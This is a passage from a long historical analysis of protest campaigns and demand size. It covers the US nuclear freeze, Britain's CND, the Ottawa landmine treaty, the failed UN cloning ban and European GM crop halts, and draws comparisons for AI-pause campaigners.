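Harrison did not classify the campaigns by the size of their demands, and his estimates show no obvious pattern. The highest is for British climate policy, where Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero emissions by 2025. The government adopted a target of 2050, and Harrison thinks that protest brought the pledge forward by one to three years. His estimate is almost as high for the opponents of SCoPEx, who made the much smaller demand that a university experiment be cancelled. Both figures are guesses about how protest affected what officials or scientists did, not about what would have happened if the protesters had asked for something else.

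## The nuclear freeze: a modest demand with mass support

In the early 1980s, American peace activists replaced a larger demand with a smaller one, a nuclear freeze, because they thought more people would accept it. About 70% of the public soon supported the freeze. The campaign left evidence of almost every kind of support, from polls and signatures to marches and votes in Congress. AI campaigners borrowed its slogan for their walkout in October 2026. But the United States never adopted the freeze, and historians still disagree about how much difference the campaign made.

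### What Forsberg left out

The idea came from Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had worked at a peace institute in Stockholm. In December 1979 she spoke to Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear coalition that wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that she told the activists that if they asked both countries to stop, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had earlier wanted to combine the freeze with a demand to end military intervention abroad, but dropped that demand before the speech.

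Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked for a mutual, verifiable freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Reductions, and perhaps abolition, would come later. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, she explained that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people.

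Polls suggest she judged the public correctly. Kemper reports in *More Than a FREEZE* that more than 80% of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, and 82% opposed unilateral American disarmament. Most people must have held both opinions. They feared the weapons and distrusted the Soviet Union, and a mutual freeze didn't require them to choose between the two fears.

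The freeze was modest only compared with unilateral disarmament or abolition. It would have left tens of thousands of warheads in place but stopped every new American and Soviet missile. Forsberg called SALT II, President Jimmy Carter's arms treaty, relatively weak because it allowed both sides to build their next generation of weapons (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987). Her proposal permitted repairs and like-for-like replacement but no modernisation. It is therefore not a narrow demand as defined here, and is closer to the conditional pause on AI, which also depends on rivals stopping together.

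The campaign's growth depended on more than its wording. Time reports that the Call attracted little attention until voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze that November. Organisers also worked hard to look respectable, putting their headquarters in St Louis, far from the East Coast peace groups, and planning to win over churches, unions and the general public before entering national politics. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 chapter, attributes the campaign's growth partly to talk of fighting and surviving a nuclear war by officials in Ronald Reagan's new administration, and to the slow start of arms negotiations.

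### Seven in ten in the polls, six in ten at the ballot box

In November 1980, the freeze won in 59 of the 62 Massachusetts towns that voted on it, in districts that also voted for Reagan. By March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings had backed it. On 12 June 1982, a crowd marched to Central Park in New York. Wittner estimates it at nearly a million people, and *Calling to Halt* at around three-quarters of a million. By either count, it was the largest political rally in American history up to then. Its theme was "Freeze the Arms Race – Fund Human Needs", so some marchers may have cared as much about social spending as about missiles.

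That November, the freeze was on the ballot in nine states and won in eight. Wisconsin's voters had already approved it in September. Wittner also counts votes in the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and only three of these localities rejected it. The National Academies count only 28 ballot measures that November, but also find that the freeze won about nine in ten. More than 18 million people voted on the freeze that year, and 60% supported it, according to an article by the peace scholar David Cortright for the Kroc Institute.

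Polls showed a larger majority for the freeze than the referendums did. Five surveys in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. Among people with an opinion, support was 78% in the polls, compared with 60% in the referendums. Part of the gap may be because the states that voted were not a random sample and pollsters also interviewed people who don't vote. But voters had also heard months of argument against the freeze, including Reagan's warning that it would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The polls on limiting AI may overstate the vote a pause would get after a similar campaign.

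The 72% support was also conditional. Kemper cites research showing that people supported a freeze only if it bound both countries, if inspectors could verify it and if the two arsenals were about equal. Opponents could therefore argue against a freeze without defending the arms race, by saying that the Soviet Union was ahead or would cheat. Reagan said that the Soviet Union was ahead and that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

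Support from organisations was just as broad. The Roman Catholic Church, most large Protestant denominations, the main trade union federation and 25 national unions endorsed the freeze. The American Nurses Association and hundreds of other national bodies, many of which had never taken a position on defence, also endorsed it. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils had endorsed it too.

### What Congress did to the demand

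None of the state and local votes was binding, so the campaign needed Congress. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that asked the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. This disappointed Forsberg, who had asked for an immediate one. The wording weakened further as the resolution gained votes.

| Version of the demand | What it asked for | Result |
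|---|---|---|
| Forsberg's Call, 1980 | An immediate mutual halt | Peace groups adopted it |
| State and local ballots, 1982 | A mutual freeze, in varying words | About 60% of voters approved |
| House resolution, August 1982 | A freeze, followed by reductions | Defeated by 204 to 202 |
| House resolution, May 1983 | A freeze as an aim of arms talks, to end if reductions did not follow in time | Passed by 278 to 149 |
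| Kennedy's Senate amendment, October 1983 | A decision on "when and how" to freeze | Set aside by 58 to 40 |
| Funding plan, 1984 | No money for warhead tests or new ballistic missiles, provided the Soviet Union also stopped | Lost supporters in Congress |

The freeze resolution that the House passed on 4 May 1983 had grown from 16 lines to 152, according to Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024). Opponents had added amendments that protected weapons research and made the freeze lapse unless reductions followed. Representative Leon Panetta told both hawks and doves that "you can interpret anything you want in this resolution". Later that month the House released $625 million for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a real freeze would have stopped.

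Dilution only partly explains why the majority grew. Supporters claimed that the November 1982 elections had brought them 20 to 30 more seats. Even if they were right, those seats would account for at most 30 of the 76 yes votes gained between August 1982 and May 1983.

The funding plan shows the trade-off between breadth and depth more clearly. In December 1983 the campaign decided to ask Congress to withhold money, which would have been legally binding. Members who had voted for both the freeze and the MX missile could no longer do so without contradicting themselves, and the National Academies record that the number of freeze supporters in Congress fell. The demand was still conditional on Soviet restraint, so its popularity with the public may not have changed much, but it had become harder for legislators to support.

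### Too little, too much

Activists had argued about the demand from the start. The sociologist Robert Benford studied such "frame disputes" among disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. Some were about the cause of the problem, such as whether to campaign against the weapons or against whatever lay behind the arms race. Others were about what to ask for and which message would appeal to the public. Moderates and radicals could agree that nuclear war was a terrible danger and still disagree on these questions.

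In California, campaigners disagreed about how much to leave out of the ballot measure. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who brought money and press attention to the state campaign, wanted the measure kept separate from other issues. These included the transfer of military money to civilian uses, one of Forsberg's own long-term aims. The measure passed, but Kemper describes the result as a tame appeal. People who had joined for the wider cause helped pass the measure, although it barely mentioned that cause.

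Activists who blockaded weapons laboratories thought the freeze was too modest a demand. One of them recalled in Waging Nonviolence, a website about protest, that his group distrusted the campaign because it seemed more focused on halting the arms race than on abolishing it. Most of the group also thought that the United States, having invented the weapons, should dismantle its own regardless of what other countries did. A reader replied that the freeze had led Americans to accept arms control as the goal and to see unilateral disarmament, once a serious option, as a fantasy. That is hard to test, but the 82% opposition to unilateral disarmament suggests that it had never been popular.

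Some of the freeze's opponents in government also said it asked for too little. Reagan supported a rival resolution that called for reductions first and a freeze afterwards, and his officials pointed out that Forsberg's proposal removed no existing weapons. Because the campaign had postponed reductions to simplify its demand, critics could claim to want more disarmament than the campaign did, though those who really wanted deep cuts could have supported a freeze as the first step.

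Other critics thought it asked for too much, or for the impossible. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called it "a false answer". The administration argued that it would lock in a Soviet lead. Many specialists who thought the two sides were about equal still doubted that anyone could negotiate a freeze quickly. Some aircraft and cruise missiles could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so a treaty would need rules for each. Checking factories might also require inspections that neither government would allow.

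Forsberg's supporters answered that a total ban on testing and production would be easier to define than a partial one, because a partial treaty has to describe everything it still permits. They also noted that diplomats had already settled many of the details in earlier talks. Both points are reasonable, but the specialists had the stronger argument about speed. The proposal's simple wording had attracted the public, but it did not specify how to treat weapons with two uses, and even the campaign's leaders had not decided.

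### Britain's larger demand

Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) asked for more in the same years. It wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, and to refuse the American cruise missiles due to arrive in 1983. Polls in the early 1980s generally found between a fifth and a third of the public in favour of unilateral disarmament, far below the share of Americans who supported a freeze. Many more people opposed the cruise missiles, a narrower issue.

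CND nevertheless drew large crowds. About a quarter of a million people marched in London in October 1981, and the rally two years later was probably larger. The 1981 march drew roughly 0.45% of Britain's population (some 56 million), while the freeze's Central Park rally drew 0.3% to 0.4% of the US population (about 232 million). If a quarter of Britons supported unilateral disarmament, CND's sympathisers were about three or four times as likely to march as the freeze's.

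This resembles the worked example, in which the ban had fewer sympathisers but a larger share of them acted. It supports that example only weakly, because many of the marchers in London may have opposed the cruise missiles without wanting unilateral disarmament, and London is much easier to reach from the rest of Britain than New York is from California.

The Labour Party adopted a non-nuclear defence policy and then lost the general election of June 1983 badly, with under 28% of the vote. The policy probably cost Labour some votes, since its own leading politicians disagreed about it in public. But a group of Labour politicians had also left to form a rival party, Margaret Thatcher had just won the Falklands War, and voters disliked other parts of the manifesto, so the defeat doesn't prove, as people often claim, that unilateralism loses elections.

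In the American presidential election of 1984, the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze, which about 70% of Americans favoured, and he lost every state but one. Two parties with very different nuclear policies both lost heavily to popular incumbents, so neither result is much evidence about how the size of a demand affects support.

The countries differed in other ways too. Giving up Britain's small arsenal would have left the balance between the superpowers much as it was, while American disarmament would have overturned it. The cruise missiles were going to bases in the British countryside, which gave CND a local grievance that most Americans did not have. The freeze campaign could win state ballots without any party's help, but CND needed a party to win a general election.

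CND and its European allies may have influenced Reagan before the freeze campaign did. In a passage quoted by the History News Network, Reagan recalled that his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early arms talks partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in West Germany and other European countries. In May 1981, Reagan agreed to pursue talks, when the freeze campaign had only just held its first national conference. Unilateral disarmament was an unpopular demand, but it could apparently still worry European governments and, through them, the United States.

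### How much the freeze changed

Wittner gives the movement a large share of the credit for the arms treaties that followed. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told his startled secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to congressional support for its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election.

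Cortright, who took part in the disarmament campaigns, stresses that Reagan softened his language and promised to negotiate before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, so Gorbachev can't explain that change. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who compared several periods of protest over arms control, also argued that public pressure can push a reluctant American government towards negotiation.

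The case against the freeze rests more on what happened to the weapons. The political scientist David Meyer, whom Kemper quotes, wrote that the alliance with national politicians put the freeze on the front page in "a stripped-down version", without the meaning its early supporters had intended. Members of Congress could vote for it to please their constituents and then fund the MX missile. NATO deployed its new missiles in Europe in 1983 as planned. Cortright himself accepts that the House resolution had no real effect on the build-up and that the talks stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power.

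Gorbachev then made concessions that were beyond the power of any American campaign. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally and agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe, which led to the INF Treaty of 1987. He said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, and he often met their leaders. That is some evidence of indirect influence, but he had other reasons to cut military spending and might well have acted without these organisations.

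The evidence that the campaign had an effect is strongest for Reagan's language and his willingness to be seen negotiating, and much weaker for the treaties. Wittner says the campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s, because the two countries had by then stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had ceased to exist by the end of 1991, which gave both sides a stronger reason to stop than public pressure did.

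The agreement the governments did reach also differed from a freeze. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, a step Forsberg had left for later, while the governments continued to modernise other weapons. The Foreign Policy Association argues that Reagan weakened the movement by embracing disarmament, and that people then stopped paying attention to the plan to end production of weapons and the material for them.

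The campaign against the MX missile, a narrower effort within the same movement, had a clearer result. The original plan was to move 200 missiles around a vast area of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities and the Mormon Church all objected, and the government abandoned the scheme. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for immediate production of the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons programme, though Congress had only held up the money. In 1985, after years of lobbying, Congress limited the programme to 50 missiles.

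Cortright describes the MX missile as "low-hanging fruit", since its basing plan was already extremely expensive and unpopular. The campaign against it still removed three-quarters of the planned missiles, more than the freeze resolution did. Some members of Congress, including Al Gore, would support the remaining missiles only if arms talks became more serious. The activists rejected that bargain, but it had the unplanned effect of putting pressure on the White House to negotiate.

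### After 1984

The campaign declined because it lost volunteers, money and attention. Public support held up, with polls still showing about 70% in favor of a freeze as the 1984 election approached. According to Kemper, the campaign spent nearly everything it had on the election and found it very hard to recover after Reagan won. Its work for Mondale had also tied a cause with support in both parties to the Democratic candidate, who backed some new missiles that a freeze would have banned.

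Reagan had meanwhile become harder to campaign against. He promised negotiations and met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the vote. The freeze did not cover his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was hard to fit into a slogan about stopping where we are. Although the weapons were still being built, people who had joined out of fear of a reckless president had less reason to keep going to meetings.

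News coverage fell quickly after 1983. *Freezing out the public* (Entman and Rojecki, 1993) argues that the media helped keep the public quiet even though a stable majority disagreed with government policy. Kemper offers a simpler explanation, that a campaign demanding a treaty became less newsworthy as a treaty got closer. Both could be true, and either would hurt a movement that relied on publicity to reach new volunteers.

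Historians disagree about how complete the decline was. Henry Maar wrote that Reagan's victory did the campaign "irreparable damage". Cortright replied that SANE, an older disarmament group, and several similar organisations had their most members around 1986, when the House voted to limit nuclear testing and cut money for the missile shield. SANE and the freeze campaign merged in 1987. In 1992, after a long effort by test-ban activists, Congress cut off funding for nuclear tests. It seems committed members moved to groups with more specific demands while the much larger public stopped taking part.

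While the campaign was still growing, the Texas Observer (1982) reported a warning from David Edwards, a professor of government in Austin. He wanted activists to discuss the steps beyond a freeze at once, because after a partial victory people might say "we took care of that" and turn to something else. Many turned away before they had won even the freeze.

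## Landmines and human cloning: two demands for a total ban

The nuclear freeze campaign asked for less than abolition and never got its freeze. Campaigners against landmines demanded a total ban, and about five years later most of the world's governments signed one. A few years after that, the United States, Costa Rica and their allies pushed at the United Nations for a total ban on human cloning. They got no treaty, and their demand helped prevent a treaty on a narrower ban that nearly every government favoured. In both cases "support" mainly means government votes and signatures, although the landmine campaign also won endorsements from unusually many organisations.

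### Better rules for mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes near it, and it can stay live for decades after a war ends. Governments agreed on limits on mines in 1980, in Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and tightened them in May 1996. The amended protocol, the narrow option, regulates mines but does not ban them, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Armies may not use mines that deminers cannot detect, and mines that don't destroy or disable themselves must stay inside fenced, marked and monitored areas.

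An account on Global Policy Forum's website describes these rules as a bargain. Western governments got a standard that suited their newer "smart" mines, which had to destroy or disable themselves within 30 days with 90% reliability. One in ten could therefore still be live a month after being laid, though a back-up mechanism had to disable nearly all of those within 120 days. All mines had to contain at least eight grams of iron so that detectors could find them. China, Pakistan and Russia, the main users and exporters of older mines, got nine years to bring their stocks up to standard.

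The talks ran by consensus, so one government could hold up any text. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, write that more than 40 states already supported a total ban by then. Their number made little difference under the consensus rule. Many people thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement possible at the time.

### A conference for governments that already agreed

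The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) started in October 1992 with a handful of charities and demanded a ban without exceptions. In her essay *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, Williams (1999), who had coordinated the campaign, counts more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries. They included human rights, refugee, children's and medical groups, and mines had disrupted the work of all of them. The maximal demand did not narrow this coalition, probably because its members had nothing to lose from a ban. The campaign also had no head office to dictate tactics, so each group could argue for the ban in its own way.

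In spring 1996 the ICBL persuaded governments that supported a ban to start meeting as a group. Canada hosted a larger conference that October, where 50 states took part and 24 observed. In his closing speech the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Williams recalls that even the keenest governments were horrified, because they had come to plan a route to a ban and Axworthy wanted one within 14 months. But they had just publicly backed a ban, so they could not easily refuse. Axworthy later admitted, in a speech published by the Acronym Institute, that he had been unsure of the result.

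Canada and its partners then set rules that favoured the maximal demand. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that had backed the declaration could vote at the final talks in Oslo that September, and a two-thirds majority could decide if they did not all agree. A government therefore had to accept the principle of a total ban before it could vote on the details. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report on the conference, notes that the chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote. He judged where the majority stood and moved on, and objectors knew that they would probably lose if they forced a vote.

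*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) argues that campaigners taught governments to see their own security interests differently. Procedure alone would not have persuaded armies to give up a weapon they used. Earlier negotiations had dealt mostly with technical standards and how soldiers should lay mines. Better rules will reduce harm caused by careless use, but if mines by their nature harm soldiers and children alike, fences and self-destruct timers only limit the damage, and a ban makes more sense.

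The United States and Britain understood this and tried to keep the second view out of the treaty's preamble. They lost, and the final text bases the ban on the principle that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants. But the stigma had limits. Negotiators dropped an early draft's description of mines as "excessively injurious" after some states complained that it implied they had been breaking international law. Governments presumably found it easier to renounce a stigmatized weapon if nobody accused them of a crime for having used it.

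The campaign also succeeded partly by chance. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo talks opened. Maslen and Herby count the press attention that followed among the reasons for success.

### What the negotiators refused and what they gave away

The United States joined the Oslo talks but wanted five changes, according to the Institute for Policy Studies: an exception for Korea, permission to keep "mixed" systems that scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines, an optional nine-year delay, a way to opt out, and a right to sign with reservations. To save the mixed systems, American diplomats proposed treating an anti-personnel mine as a legal anti-tampering device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

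Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to accept some of the American demands, but African states refused. They made up about a third of the participants, included heavily mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique, and had enough votes to deny any concession a two-thirds majority. The American delegation dropped its demand for the Korean exception and asked for the delay instead, then withdrew when the others rejected that too. Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* quotes Axworthy as saying that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

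Delegates also doubted that an exception would gain much. They told Velin that China and Russia would not sign even a much weaker text, so an exception would have brought in at most one great power, the United States. That was a good reason to refuse, although the United States had the world's strongest armed forces and might have pressed its allies to follow.

Governments did compromise on some parts of the treaty. Austria wrote the first draft in late 1996, and comparing it with the final text shows where.

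| Issue | First Austrian draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use of mines | Prohibited | Prohibited "under any circumstances" |
| Destruction of stockpiles | Within one year, or two with a deferral | Within four years |
| Clearance of laid mines | Within five years, or seven with an extension | Within ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, with no exit during a war |

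Negotiators kept the prohibition intact but made concessions on deadlines and were lenient about verification. Some governments wanted detailed checks, as in earlier disarmament treaties, but the Red Cross urged them not to let the issue delay the ban. Members report each year on their stocks and minefields, and a majority of them can send a fact-finding mission if they suspect cheating. Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal, even those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with the mine.

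The Oslo talks extended the duty to clear mines to all mined areas, but also gave governments an extra year to destroy their stockpiles. So Williams is only partly right to suggest that the talks were perhaps the first to end with a stronger text than the draft they started from. Still, unlike the freeze resolution in Congress, the prohibition itself did not weaken as it gained support.

### Signatures without the great powers

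Maslen and Herby count 121 governments that signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, while The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World* gives 122. The treaty came into force in March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

The number of signatures overstates how much changed immediately. The Arms Control Association reported that nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories had no landmine problem, and American officials often pointed out that states which had not promised to sign accounted for half or more of the world's past activity with anti-personnel mines. Joining therefore required little change from many governments, though for some, such as Cambodia and Mozambique, it meant decades of clearance.

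Campaigners expected the stigma to affect countries that had not signed, and for a while it seemed to. ICBL's *Treaty in Detail* says that non-members have mostly respected the spirit of the agreement. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the ban, except in Korea. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Bower attributes the change to activists and American politicians, who spent years pointing out the gap between what officials said about civilian suffering and what they did.

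By then the United States had roughly the policy it had asked for at Oslo, but no treaty bound it to keep that policy. The Trump administration reversed the limits in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. If the United States had signed in 1997 with an exception for Korea, the limits might have been harder to undo. But it had also wanted a way to opt out, so the difference could have been small.

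### When members felt threatened

No country had left the Ottawa Convention before December 2025. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew within about two months. UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* dates Lithuania's exit to 27 December and Finland's to 10 January 2026, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) dates Poland's to 20 February. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

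Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not release members during a war. Ukraine has claimed to "suspend" its obligations, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit. It has been making and using mines, some of them 3D-printed.

These events suggest that the treaty demanded less of its members than its absolute wording implied. Most members had promised to give up a weapon they did not expect to need, and some of those that later needed it broke the promise or left. Finland, reluctant from the start, attended the Oslo talks only as an observer and asked for much more time to destroy its stockpiles.

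A softer treaty might have kept all five countries as members. At Oslo one state proposed letting governments use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances", and the others rejected this because they thought it would undermine the whole treaty. With that clause, Poland could have stayed in the treaty and laid its mines legally, but civilians near the border would be no safer.

Even a promise that governments later break can have lasting effects. Members had to destroy their stockpiles, so Finland and Poland now have to manufacture mines again, which takes years and costs money. The withdrawals involve only five of the 167 countries ever bound by the treaty. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a French news report, states that the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025 and Lebanon in 2026, and that the treaty now has 162 members, with 35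 states outside it.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production. About half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, so the toll is better evidence of the treaty's limited reach than of failure among its members.

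### Agreement about babies, disagreement about embryos

To clone a human embryo, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell from the person they want to copy. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would implant the embryo in a womb to produce a baby. In research cloning, often called "therapeutic" cloning, scientists destroy the embryo after a few days to extract stem cells, which they hope will help treat disease.

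In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the UN negotiate a treaty against reproductive cloning alone. The ban would have been permanent, but the demand was narrow because nobody was known to have cloned a baby and few governments wanted to let anyone try. The Washington Times (2003) reported that almost all governments had agreed to prohibit it. Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports embryo research, wrote in *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* that every UN member had agreed on the terms of the treaty first proposed in 2001.

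The United States, Costa Rica, Spain and others wanted to ban both kinds of cloning. They argued that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would in effect authorize creating human embryos to destroy them. They also thought that once laboratories had cloned embryos, nobody could reliably stop a doctor from implanting one. According to the journalist Arieff, Nigeria's envoy feared that researchers would look to African women as an easy source of the material they needed.

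Belgium proposed a rival text that would have left research cloning legal. The American and Costa Rican draft was stricter than US law, so the US government was asking other governments to accept a ban that Congress had not passed.

On 6 November 2003, the two sides met in the General Assembly's legal committee, where every UN member has a vote. Before the committee could vote on either draft, Iran, acting for the 57-nation Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed by one vote. Belgium and India spoke for it and Spain and Uganda against it, according to a United Nations press release.

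| Date | Body | Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Legal committee | Delay the subject for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| December 2003 | General Assembly | Delay it for one year instead | Agreed without a vote | | |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal committee | A non-binding declaration against human cloning | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | The same declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

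If one supporter of the delay had switched sides, the motion would have failed and the committee could have voted on the drafts. The United States claimed as many as 100 supporters among the UN's 191 members, so the total ban might well have won. But it would have had little effect on the countries that mattered most for research. In December, when supporters of the total ban tried to overturn the delay, Britain's representative said his country would never join a treaty against therapeutic cloning, according to United Nations' *GENERAL ASSEMBLY DECIDES TO INCLUDE ITEM ON REPRODUCTIVE CLONING IN ITS AGENDA*. The Assembly then compromised on a one-year delay after what UN News' *General Assembly delays debate on reproductive cloning treaty by a year* (2003) calls intensive talks.

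The demand for a total ban blocked the partial one mainly because governments that agreed on banning the cloning of babies disagreed about cloning for research. Those that wanted to ban both would not accept one ban without the other, and those that wanted to protect research would not risk losing a vote on a total ban. According to CBS News' *U.N. Shelves Cloning Ban*, the delay stopped the committee from voting on either proposal. Belgium, which had proposed the partial ban, voted for the delay.

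The advocates of a total ban don't deserve all the blame. Some of them believed that research cloning destroyed human lives, so in their view the French and German proposal left out the more common wrong. The proposal's supporters could also have accepted a total ban or taken their own treaty outside the UN. But it is hard to see who would have stopped the original proposal if no one had demanded a total ban.

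In November 2004 the legal committee avoided another divisive vote by agreeing to work on a declaration instead of a treaty. The declaration called on governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that thought research cloning was compatible with both could claim to be complying already. Britain still voted against the declaration because the text did not clearly allow research.

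In the final vote, 84 countries, or 44% of UN members, voted in favor. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) reported after the February vote that all the Islamic nations had abstained. India, which voted no, said its research would continue, according to Rediff's *UN General Assembly bans all types of cloning* (2005). Britain said the same.

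Supporters still called the vote a victory. C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human*, from a group that opposes research cloning, quotes Costa Rica's ambassador on the declaration's "undeniable moral and political authority". His claim had some basis, since the landmine treaty shows that a norm can influence governments that reject it. But governments that had given up their own mines backed the landmine norm, whereas the cloning declaration was not binding and met open defiance on the day it passed.

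The failure may have done little harm so far. Many countries banned reproductive cloning on their own, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. A treaty would have been most useful in countries that had no such law.

### Why the results differed

American power does not explain why the two campaigns had different results, because the United States failed to get its way in both. It wanted exceptions to the ban on mines, and it wanted a total ban on cloning. Four other differences seem more important, though two cases are too few to show how much each contributed.

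| | Landmines | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Did important states value the activity? | Yes, for defending borders | Yes, for medical research |
| Did decisions need consensus? | Yes in the 1996 talks, no at Oslo | Not formally, but many states wanted it |
| Was the narrow option a step or a substitute? | Campaigners thought it inadequate but did not oppose it | Supporters of a total ban saw it as approval of research |
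| Who could act without the holdouts? | Any 40 states could start the treaty | Any state could pass a law, but only for its own territory |

Important states valued both landmines and cloning. A narrower ban on cloning could have separated the use they valued from the one they feared, since a rule against implanting cloned embryos would still have allowed stem-cell research. Mines had no such clear division. At Oslo, Australia proposed exempting mines that could harm only combatants, but the other states rejected this, partly because they did not believe such mines existed. A total ban loses less support when no clear line separates useful from harmful uses. Proposals to ban superintelligence raise the same problem of definition.

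Voting rules only partly explain the different outcomes. The landmine ban required leaving a forum that worked by consensus, but the cloning talks were already in a body that could decide by majority, and that majority produced only a declaration. Most governments that voted for the delay in 2003 told Arieff's sources or the committee that such a divisive subject needed consensus. Their argument was practical as well as tactical, because a majority can adopt a treaty but cannot make the minority join it.

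Views of the narrow option differed more sharply. Williams calls the convention that governments amended in 1996 a failed treaty, yet the preamble to the total ban on landmines welcomed the amended protocol and urged countries to ratify it. The two could coexist, and the protocol still limits how some countries outside the ban may use mines. Maslen and Herby describe it as the absolute minimum for states that keep using them. A treaty banning only reproductive cloning could have been a similar minimum, accepted by everyone while the argument about research cloning continued. Its opponents feared that the argument would end there, leaving research cloning permitted because the treaty didn't mention it.

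Finally, the landmine treaty was useful even without the countries that refused to sign. When Mozambique clears a minefield, its farmers are safer whether or not China keeps its stockpile of mines. A cloning treaty among willing governments would have added much less, since most of them could ban cloning at home. France and Germany could have followed Canada's example and invited those governments to sign a treaty outside the UN, but a doctor who wanted to clone a baby could have opened a clinic in a country that hadn't signed.

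## What happened after temporary halts were won

The proposed bans on landmines and human cloning had no end date, but most AI campaigners ask for a halt that could end, so it matters what governments do when someone proposes lifting one. Four earlier halts ended in different ways. European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops for more than five years, and farmers there still grow very few of them. New York State suspended fracking and then banned it. The halts on gene splicing and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous ended with rules that let most of the work go ahead.

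For these four cases, the evidence is mostly decisions by governments and regulators. A fifth case, deep-sea mining, is still undecided. In that case, "support" means public statements by governments, which commit them to much less than a binding vote would.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The first shipments of American GM crops arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it can't have helped officials convince shoppers that a new food was safe.

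The protests were small, and none in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people. But environmentalists, consumer groups, churches and farmers all took part. Some wanted labels on food, and others wanted an end to GM crops. In Britain, more than 100 organisations joined the Five Year Freeze, an alliance that asked for five years without commercial planting, imports or patents. Britain's large supermarket chains acted before most politicians did, removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products between March 1998 and spring 1999.

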